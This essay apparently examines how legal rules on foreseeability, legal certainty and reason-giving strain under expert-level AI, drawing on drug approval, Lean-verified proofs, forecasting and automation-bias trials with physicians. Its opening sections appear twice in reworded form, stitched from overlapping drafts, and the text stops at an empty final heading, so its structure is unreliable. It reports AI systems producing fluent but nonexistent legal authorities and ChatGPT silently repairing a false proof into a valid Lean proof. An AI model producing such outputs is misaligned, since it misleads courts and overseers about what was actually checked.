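# Legal rules that assume people can understand, predict and check decisions, and where expert-level AI reasoning strains them

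## What the law means by understanding, predicting and checking

Most legal systems decide who is liable for a harm, and whether an official decision stands, by looking at what people knew and what they could have known. Negligence law makes careless people pay for the damage they cause, and courts applying it ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger. Criminal courts usually ask what the accused intended. A tribunal has to give reasons so that the losing side can contest them, and a drug company has to show regulators its trial results before selling a medicine. These rules developed when decisions came from people or from machines following people's instructions.

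Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, points out that lawyers learn a person's reasons by cross-examining the person, reading old e-mails and memos, and relying on shared assumptions about how people behave. A modern artificial intelligence (AI) system gives them much less evidence of its reasons. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its answers fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. Afterwards, even the people who built it may be unable to trace how it gets from a question to an answer. Such systems now give expert-level advice in medicine, law and other fields, and the people who receive it often have to act before anyone can check it.

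How much expert-level AI reasoning strains a legal rule depends on what people must be able to do for the rule to work, and lawyers' terms for these abilities are imprecise. A recent example is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement on how existing English law applies. The Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the statement defines AI as autonomous technology and gives autonomy three marks: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control. These are separate conditions, and none of them concerns whether anyone can find out that the answer was right. For example, a route-planning app is unpredictable, opaque and hard to control for a driver, who can still tell on arrival whether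 it led to the right address.

### Four separate abilities

The ordinary word "understand" covers at least four abilities:

- Prediction: saying in advance what a system will do with a given input.
- Comprehension: grasping how and why a person or a system reached a conclusion.
- Verification: establishing that the conclusion is correct, whether or not anyone comprehends it.
- Explanation: giving somebody else an account of the conclusion and the route to it.

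Medicine has long accepted drugs that are shown to work before anyone understands how. A drug's mechanism of action is the biological interaction through which it produces its effect. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to know the mechanism, provided that the drug proves safe and has some efficacy. For example, doctors have prescribed metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, for decades, and how it works is still largely unclear. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which covers 2013 to 2023, counts 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms among 583 FDA approvals, about one in twelve. Understanding the mechanism still helps researchers anticipate side effects. A company that understands it well may even be able to shorten or skip phase 2 trials, the middle stage of testing in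 patients, so knowing why a drug works can replace some of the evidence that it works.

Arithmetic gives a clearer example. Someone who says that 8,051 is 83 times 97 may have found the factors by luck, or by a method nobody else could follow, but anyone can quickly check the claim by multiplying the two numbers.

Being able to predict a decision is also different from understanding it, though this is less obvious because some scholars define understanding as the ability to predict. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas 2018) treats the ability to simulate a model as the minimum form of understanding it. Simulating a model means running it in one's head to get from any input to the right output, or at least working out how a change in some inputs would change the result. Selbst and Barocas concede that this definition doesn't cover why the model behaves as it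 does. Bathaee gives the example of a model that predicts how long a person takes to run a mile by multiplying height, weight and age each by a fixed number and adding the results. Anyone with a pencil can simulate that model perfectly and still have no idea why the multiplier for height is what it is. People can also understand a rule without being able to predict its results. Suppose someone puts one grain of rice on a table today and each day adds twice as many as the day before. A child can fully understand the rule, yet few adults would guess that more than 500 million grains are added on the thirtieth day alone.

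A reader may likewise follow a whole argument and still not know whether its conclusion is true. For example, a specialist may reason correctly in a letter from a kidney test result to a reduced dose, but the reader cannot tell from the letter whether the laboratory mixed up two blood samples.

Of the four, explanation is the easiest to have without the others. A call-centre worker can read out the reason for a refused loan without knowing how the bank scores applicants. The Taskforce's statement mentions lawyers who submitted AI-generated authorities that did not exist to courts. Those documents were fluent but false about the law. An explanation can also be false about its own origin. Suppose a loan officer turns an applicant down out of dislike and writes that the applicant's debts are too high. The debts may really be too high, and refusal may even be the right decision, but the letter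 does not give the officer's real reason. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the usual term for whether an explanation describes what actually produced the answer.

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen make this complaint about software tools that generate explanations for opaque models after the fact. *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023) distinguishes such "explainable" AI from "interpretable" AI, whose workings people can follow directly. Babic and Cohen think the after-the-fact explanations have very little value for lawmakers who want transparency, though they accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate.

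Medicine has an older and more demanding idea of explanation. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, for whom a justification shows that a recommendation is reasonable by the principles of the field, including what is known about causes and effects. Such a justification can be good without describing how the decision was reached. For example, a doctor who chose a dose on a hunch may later use pharmacology to give a sound defense of it. Whether the hunch matters depends on why the patient or a court wanted the explanation.

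### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, when a company or government keeps the system to itself. The second is lack of training, when an observer has the code but cannot read it. The third is a mismatch between the way people reason and the way a machine computes, using huge numbers of variables at once. The distinction matters in court because the remedies differ. A judge can order a company to open its files, and a party can hire an expert who reads code. Neither step fixes the mismatch, because even an expert with full access cannot follow the computation.

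Selbst and Barocas, who build on Burrell's scheme, see little that is new in secrecy or in the need for expertise. Companies scored consumers without telling them long before machine learning, and firms have ordinary reasons to hide how they decide, such as protecting a trade secret or stopping applicants from gaming the test. They do find two properties of machine learning distinctive, though people tend to confuse them.

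They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. Bathaee's running model has none of the properties that cause this. It is linear, so each extra year of age adds the same number of seconds. It is therefore also monotonic, which means that a change in one direction always pushes the result the same way. It is continuous, so a slightly heavier runner gets a slightly different prediction and never a sudden jump. And it has three input variables, few enough to hold in mind. If the effect of weight reversed at certain ages, the prediction jumped at arbitrary thresholds, and thousands of variables all interacted, an expert could see every number in the model and still be unable to simulate it. Large neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, are much closer to this second kind. As Bathaee explains, no single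 unit in such a network encodes a distinct part of the decision, so there is no one place to look for the reason.

The other property is nonintuitiveness, which means that a model's logic makes no sense to anyone, even if people can read its rules. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, in which a marketer knows which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they eat at breakfast. Anyone can apply this rule, but nobody knows why it should hold. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it suggests a result opposite to what one expected, and people have no expectations about how fruit relates to shoes.

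On this argument, I think this second property is more awkward for lawyers, because disclosure does not change it.

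## What the law means by understanding, predicting and checking

Most legal systems decide who is responsible for a harm, and whether an official decision stands, by looking at what people knew and could have known. In negligence cases, which concern harm caused by carelessness, a court asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger. Criminal courts usually ask what the accused intended. A tribunal must give reasons so that the losing side can challenge them, and a drug company must show regulators its trial results before selling a medicine. These rules developed when people made decisions, or machines made them by following people's instructions.

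Artificial intelligence (AI) fits that background badly. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, points out that lawyers learn a person's reasons by cross-examining the person, reading old e-mails and memos, and relying on shared assumptions about how people behave. A modern AI system gives them much less evidence to work with. Engineers give the system many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers fit them, so no one writes the rule it follows. Afterwards even its developers may be unable to trace how it gets from a question to an answer. Such systems now give expert-level advice in medicine, law and other fields, and the people who receive it often have to act on it before anyone can check it.

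How much trouble this causes for a legal rule depends on what people must be able to do for the rule to work, and lawyers describe those abilities loosely. One example is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement on how existing English law applies. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement defines AI as autonomous technology and identifies autonomy by three separate features: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited control for the user. None of these concerns whether anyone can find out that the answer was right. A route-planning app is unpredictable, opaque and hard to control for the driver, who still soon learns whether it led to the right address.

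### Four separate abilities

The ordinary word "understand" covers at least four abilities:

- Prediction: saying in advance what a system will do with a given input.
- Comprehension: grasping how and why a person or a system reached a conclusion.
- Verification: establishing that the conclusion is correct, whether or not anyone comprehends it.
- Explanation: giving somebody else an account of the conclusion and the route to it.

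Medicine has long accepted drugs that have been tested but are not fully understood. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to know a drug's mechanism of action, the biological interaction through which it produces its effect, provided that the drug proves safe and has some efficacy. Doctors have prescribed metformin for type 2 diabetes for decades, for example, though how it works remains largely unclear. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which covers 2013 to 2023, counts 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms among 583 FDA approvals, about one in twelve. Knowing the mechanism still helps researchers anticipate side effects. It can also replace some of the evidence that a drug works, since a company that understands the mechanism well may even be able to shorten or skip phase 2 trials,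 the middle stage of testing in patients.

Arithmetic gives a clearer example. Someone may have found that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by luck, or by a method nobody else could follow, but others can quickly check the answer by multiplying the two numbers.

Predicting a model's output is also different from understanding the model, though the difference is less obvious because some scholars define understanding as a kind of prediction. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) say that the minimum form of understanding a model is being able to simulate it, which means working through it mentally from any input to the right output, or at least working out how changing some inputs would change the result. They concede that this definition leaves out why the model behaves as it does. Bathaee gives the example of a model that predicts how long a person takes to run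 a mile by multiplying height, weight and age each by a fixed number and adding the results. Someone could simulate that model perfectly and still have no idea why the multiplier for height is what it is. People can also understand a rule without being able to predict its results. If one grain of rice is put on a table today and the number added doubles each day, a child can fully grasp the rule, but few adults would guess that more than 500 million grains are added on the thirtieth day alone.

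A reader may likewise follow a whole argument and be unable to tell whether its conclusion is true. For example, a specialist's letter may reason flawlessly from a kidney test to a reduced dose, but if the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, a reader could not tell from the letter.

Of these abilities, explanation is the easiest to have without the others. A call-centre worker can read out the reason for a refused loan without knowing how the bank scores applicants. The Society for Computers and Law reports that the Taskforce's examples include lawyers who submitted non-existent, AI-generated authorities to courts. Those documents were fluent but false about the law. An explanation can also misstate how the decision was made. For example, a loan officer might refuse an applicant out of dislike and write that the applicant's debts are too high. The debts may really be too high, and refusal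 may even be the right decision, but the letter lacks faithfulness, the usual term for whether an explanation reports what actually produced the answer.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, make this sort of complaint about software tools that generate explanations for opaque models after the fact. They distinguish such "explainable" AI from "interpretable" AI, whose workings people can follow directly, and they think after-the-fact explanations have very little value for lawmakers who want transparency. They accept that choosing an interpretable model sometimes means losing accuracy.

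Medicine has an older and more demanding idea of explanation. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who held that a justification shows that a recommendation is reasonable by the principles of the field, including what its practitioners know about causes and effects. Such a justification can be good without being faithful to how the decision was made. For example, a doctor who chose a dose on a hunch may later defend it soundly from pharmacology. Whether the hunch matters depends on why the patient or a court wanted the explanation.

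### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, when a company or government keeps the system to itself; lack of training, when an observer has the code but cannot read it; and a mismatch between the way a machine computes, with huge numbers of variables at once, and the way people reason. The source matters in court because the remedies differ. A judge can order a company to open its files, and a party to a lawsuit can hire an expert who reads code. Neither step fixes the mismatch, because even an expert with full access cannot follow how the system reaches its output.

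Selbst and Barocas, who build on Burrell's scheme, see little new in secrecy or the need for expertise. Firms can hide how they make decisions without using machine learning, and they have ordinary reasons to do so, such as protecting a trade secret or stopping applicants from gaming the test. Selbst and Barocas find machine learning distinctive for two other properties, which people often conflate.

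They call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they defy practical inspection. Bathaee's running model has none of the features that cause this problem. It is linear, so each extra year of age adds the same number of seconds. It is therefore also monotonic, which means that a change in one direction always pushes the result the same way. It is continuous, so a small change in weight never makes the prediction jump. It also has only three input variables, few enough to hold in mind. If the effect of weight reversed at certain ages, the prediction jumped at arbitrary thresholds, and thousands of interacting variables replaced the three, even an expert who could see every number would be unable to simulate the model. Large neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, are close to this extreme. Bathaee explains that their decisions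 are spread so widely over thousands of units that the reason can't be found in any one place.

The other property, nonintuitiveness, means that nobody can make sense of a model's logic, even if they can read it. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, in which marketers know which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they eat at breakfast. Anyone can apply this rule, but nobody knows why it should hold. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it suggests a result opposite to what one expected, and people have no expectations about how fruit relates to shoes.

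Nonintuitiveness is the harder of the two problems for lawyers, because disclosure doesn't solve it. Requiring models to rely on causes rather than correlations doesn't help much either, since the real causes of what a person does on a given day (mood, sleep, food and much else) can be as tangled and surprising as any correlation. Selbst and Barocas propose that lawyers look instead at how the model was developed, using documents that record which options its developers considered and what constraints they worked under. The proposal is sensible, but it addresses a somewhat different question. Such records are evidence that people took care, and a careful team can still produce a model whose logic nobody understands.

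### Two senses of foreseeability

Lawyers use "foreseeable" for two different things. In liability law it is about harm. In a standard American textbook quoted by Bathaee, Dan Dobbs writes that the defendant must have been reasonably able to foresee the kind of harm the injured person suffered. Dobbs adds that the word is a sort of shorthand for harm the defendant should have avoided by acting more carefully. Bathaee concludes from this that foreseeability cannot be proven when the system is a black box, because its makers and users do not know its effects in advance.

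That step seems unjustified, because Dobbs's test concerns kinds of harm, and predicting a particular output is a different, harder task. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open cannot predict which visitor it will attack, but can foresee that it may maul someone. The black box argument is stronger where the kind of harm is new.

The other sense is about the law. Legal certainty is the requirement that people can know in advance what the law demands and how officials and courts will apply it. The European Court of Human Rights gave it a much-quoted form in 1979, in a case that the *Sunday Times* brought against the United Kingdom. English courts had barred the newspaper from printing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, while claims against the company that sold it were pending. The newspaper objected that the rules on contempt of court behind the ban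 were too vague, and partly too novel, to count as law. The Court held that a person must be able to foresee the consequences of an action to a reasonable degree, "if need be with appropriate advice". It did not ask for absolute certainty, which it thought unattainable, and it warned that too much certainty makes the law rigid. On this point the newspaper lost. Its editor had admitted that lawyers told him the article was in a different category from earlier ones, because it touched on liability. (The newspaper won the case on another ground, that the ban was not necessary in a democratic society.)

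The phrase about advice means that legal certainty only ever required that someone competent could understand the law on ordinary people's behalf, in time to be of use, and never that they could understand it unaided.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the usual reason for such requirements, which is that people cannot guide their conduct by rules they cannot know or obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists his eight principles: rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and what officials do should match the rules they have declared. An opaque system strains the last of these most. Even if a statute on housing benefit is short and clear, a claimant may be unable to foresee the outcome if the benefits office applies it through a system whose outputs its own staff cannot predict.

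The list rests on a view of what people are like. In a passage reprinted in the Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on “The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality”*, Fuller holds that anyone who governs by rules must regard people as responsible agents, able to understand rules, follow them and answer for their failures. He also describes cases that don't fit this view, as when a river shifts its bed and moves twenty acres off someone's land. Nobody intended the change or was careless, so the usual questions about fault don't settle the matter. When neither side is clearly at fault, Fuller writes, lawyers turn to the nearest substitute and ask who had the best chance to prevent the harm.

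### Systems that write out their reasons

Much of the legal writing on black boxes dates from a time when the machine gave no reasons at all. Bathaee described AI that would decide much as people do "without being able to communicate its reasons". One of the examples was a network that detects cancer in images more accurately than experienced doctors, but gives the doctor only a label or a score. Current expert-level systems grew out of language models, which are networks trained on enormous amounts of text. They answer in sentences, lay out steps, cite studies and respond to follow-up questions. The underlying network is as inscrutable as before, so the text may not reflect how the system reached its conclusion. Even if it does, the reader may be unable to check it, because it draws on more research than one person can absorb or depends on an argument that only a few specialists could assess,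 given several days.

The text is still useful, because a reader can look up a citation or redo a sum, which nobody can do with a bare score. Researchers have measured how well people do this kind of checking. But spot checks work best on sloppy arguments. If a system seldom gets a citation wrong, its remaining mistakes are presumably in the steps that take an expert longest to check. A legal rule that only requires reasons to be given has also become very easy to satisfy.

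### The dosing case

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses, which makes the hospital the system's deployer. A separate company developed the system. For one patient, the system recommends an unusual dose and supplies 60 pages of reasoning. The system has been right in 97 of 100 past cases, while specialists are right in 90 of 100. Checking the reasoning would take a week, but the doctor has an hour to decide. The doctor follows the recommendation, and the patient comes to harm.

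The doctor could not have predicted this dose, but knew that a wrong dose of the drug can injure people. Reading 60 pages in an hour leaves no time to test anything, so the doctor understands the reasoning only partly at best and cannot verify this recommendation. The doctor can still give the family plenty of explanation by handing them all 60 pages. The doctor can also verify the system in another way, by its record over past patients, much as a prescriber of metformin can rely on that drug's record. The system's record is weaker evidence in one way, because metformin is the same molecule every time and the system gives each patient a new answer.

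The record covers only a hundred cases. By the standard calculation, 97 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of about 91 to 99 percent, and 90 out of 100 with about 82 to 95 percent, so the ranges overlap. The 97 is also an average over all patients, most of whom presumably got ordinary doses. Specialists would probably not have chosen an unusual dose, so the doctor needs to know how often the system is right when it disagrees with them.

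Suppose both figures come from the same hundred patients, each of whom had one correct dose. If the system's three mistakes all concerned patients whom the specialists got right, the two differed 13 times and the system was right in ten of those cases, or 77 percent. If the specialists made the same three mistakes, the two differed only seven times and the system was right every time. The headline figures are consistent with both possibilities. Both favour following the system when the two differ, though by very different margins. The figures also don't measure how bad the mistakes were, and three overdoses can do more damage than ten doses that were slightly too low.

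Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI systems are more accurate and reliable than practitioners, practitioners have a prima facie obligation to follow the systems' verdicts, meaning they should do so unless something outweighs that obligation. The implication worries Bjerring and Busch because a doctor who cannot see how a system reached its verdict has little to share with the patient when they decide on treatment together. But Selbst and Barocas cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that people who overrule a formula's score because they believe they know something extra about the case are wrong more often than not.

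In the dosing case, the dose may have been a mistake, or it may have been the best choice on the evidence and harmed the patient anyway. Nobody knows which, or whether the dose a specialist would have chosen would have avoided the harm.

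## When people can and cannot check an AI system's reasoning

Checking the recommendation in the dosing case would take a week. Other expert-level answers take minutes to check, including some that specialists had failed to find for decades. The time it takes to check an answer has little to do with the time it took to find it. It depends on whether people can check the answer against a published number, the rules of logic, an event that hasn't happened yet, or only another expert's judgment.

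### Answers that are easy to confirm

In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much internet traffic. Part of each curve comes from a number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where it got them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to plant a weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke phrase.

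Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the question to an internal model without any hints. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the model found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary 1990s random-number generator, started from the computer's clock.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, checked it with a separate program that follows the same procedure. Anyone who starts the generator at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and goes through its candidates in order will find that the 1,842nd is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Valsorda did not need to follow the model's search or trust it.

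The match shows where the numbers came from, but the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for the missing ones. The match also doesn't show whether the NSA could have rigged the curves. Valsorda argues that even if the agency had been free to pick any second of 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable candidates, it would have had about a billion options, too few to hit a small class of weak curves on purpose. A programmer can rerun the generator, but judging this argument requires a cryptographer.

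### Proofs that software checks

Mathematicians can confirm an argument that no person has followed. They write it in a formal language such as Lean, which breaks a proof into steps basic enough for a program to check. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models generated the final proof on 18 October, a Lean version followed the next day, and OpenAI published both.

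Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before they understood why. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

This kind of checking used to be slow and expensive. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math has formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages and which "no human had fully understood". It says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

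People still have to check that a formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of them came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, according to the paper, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A similar gap appeared in December with OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying manuscripts assert that there are infinitely many.

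A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the Lean proof might well have concluded that the original argument was sound.

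They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity by assuming control over four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute the theorem and take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A court or regulator can therefore treat a Lean certificate as excellent evidence for the theorem, but not as good evidence that the accompanying written proof is correct.

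Software of this kind can do little for the dosing case. It could check the unit conversions and compare the dose with a published maximum. But before it could check that the dose was right, someone would have to state exactly what makes a dose right for this patient, which is most of what the doctor needs to know.

### Forecasts and single decisions

Anyone can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. An 80 percent chance of rain may have been a good forecast even if the day stayed dry, so forecasting contests score people over many questions.

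By that measure, AI systems have caught up quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and far too small a gap to distinguish from luck. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). These systems' results do not carry over to AI in general. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question.

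A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds of question either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse. Experts there still rated it below the best human forecasters in 2026. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because if the city doesn't cut the budget, nobody finds out what the cut would have done.

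A treatment decision depends on predicting how one patient would respond to each option. The doctor sees what happens on the chosen dose but not what would have happened on another, so even a full recovery doesn't confirm that the recommendation was right.

Experiments on medical advice give some idea of how much work a direct check takes. A 2025 trial of ChatGPT, described below, used fictitious cases written to have a known correct diagnosis. The researchers still used three physicians and an expert-validated scoring guide to mark the answers, because a diagnosis can be reasonable in some respects and poor in others. A doctor on a ward has no known correct diagnosis to compare with the AI system's answer, and usually no group of physicians to assess it.

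Legal arguments are similar. A lawyer can confirm in a few minutes that a cited case exists and contains the quoted passage, but competent lawyers disagree about whether the argument built on it is good. A judgment doesn't settle that question as an election settles a forecast, because a higher court may reverse it. Even mathematical proofs can't always be checked quickly. OpenAI has a 1,147-page AI-generated claimed proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced that it is correct.

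### Doctors who receive wrong advice

When no quick check exists, the usual safeguard is a person who reviews the output. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that this depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Later sections discuss why this matters for whether professionals must check what they rely on and whether a human overseer protects anyone.

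*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations were error-free, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Most of the loss presumably came from the three altered cases, which would put the difference on those cases nearer 28 points. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

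The physicians' training evidently didn't protect them fully, but the trial had no group working without AI. A physician who spotted a planted error and reasoned alone would probably still have scored lower than a colleague who had been given the right answer. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below a baseline. The harm therefore looks real, even if the Pakistani figure overstates it.

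An earlier experiment, which did not use a language model, found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

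The experiments included errors in half the cases in one and 30 percent of the later suggestions in the other, while the dosing system makes three in a hundred. It isn't obvious how this difference affects the results. Doctors who often see a system fail may learn to distrust it, so people who use a reliable system might be less alert when it fails. The participants also had no patients to examine or colleagues to ask, and their mistakes couldn't harm anyone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases like these. Its own experiment, with live AI prompts during simulated consultations, still found a sign of overreliance.

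One remedy has had some success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light, averaged from the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings suggested which cases deserved a closer look, but did not help the physicians understand the reasoning any better. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues because the physicians saw them together. The errors were also planted, and the three other models might be worse at catching mistakes they would have made themselves.

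More checking doesn't always improve decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, no real difference, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. A JAMA essay reported by Medical Economics argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also tends to beat people working with AI. If that holds for the dosing system, a doctor who overrides it after a partial check will do more harm than good on average, even while catching some of its mistakes. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) warns against judging these tools only by trust, reliance or performance on the AI's own task, because these measures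 often miss when the AI is useful to clinicians.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Evidence is mixed, even within a single study, on whether doctors accept fewer wrong answers from an AI system when they can see its reasoning.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, including scans, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). A control group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Neither the bare diagnosis nor the list made a statistically significant difference.

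Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't fit that conclusion very well. When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning steps gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for those who saw only a diagnosis. The figure was 80 percent for those who saw the ranked list, although a list of alternatives might be expected to make them reconsider.

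The step-by-step format may have helped partly because the model was right more often when it wrote out its steps. It was right in 80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent when it gave only an answer and 65 percent for the first answer on its list. The step-by-step group still did better when the analysis adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, but this also removed cases where the advice mattered most. The researchers also counted any answer that matched the model's as following its advice, although a radiologist can reach the same wrong diagnosis unaided.

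Other research supports this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered questions about rare blood diseases, answered again after seeing a model's answer, and then a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers lower, so some seem to have noticed a problem without being able to fix it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to corroborate, which fits the dosing case well.

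The explanations that helped radiologists in Spitzer's study averaged 189 words. Sixty pages of reasoning would be more than a hundred times as long. The study does not show whether reasoning of that length helps an expert who has an hour to check it, or only makes the answer look better supported.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

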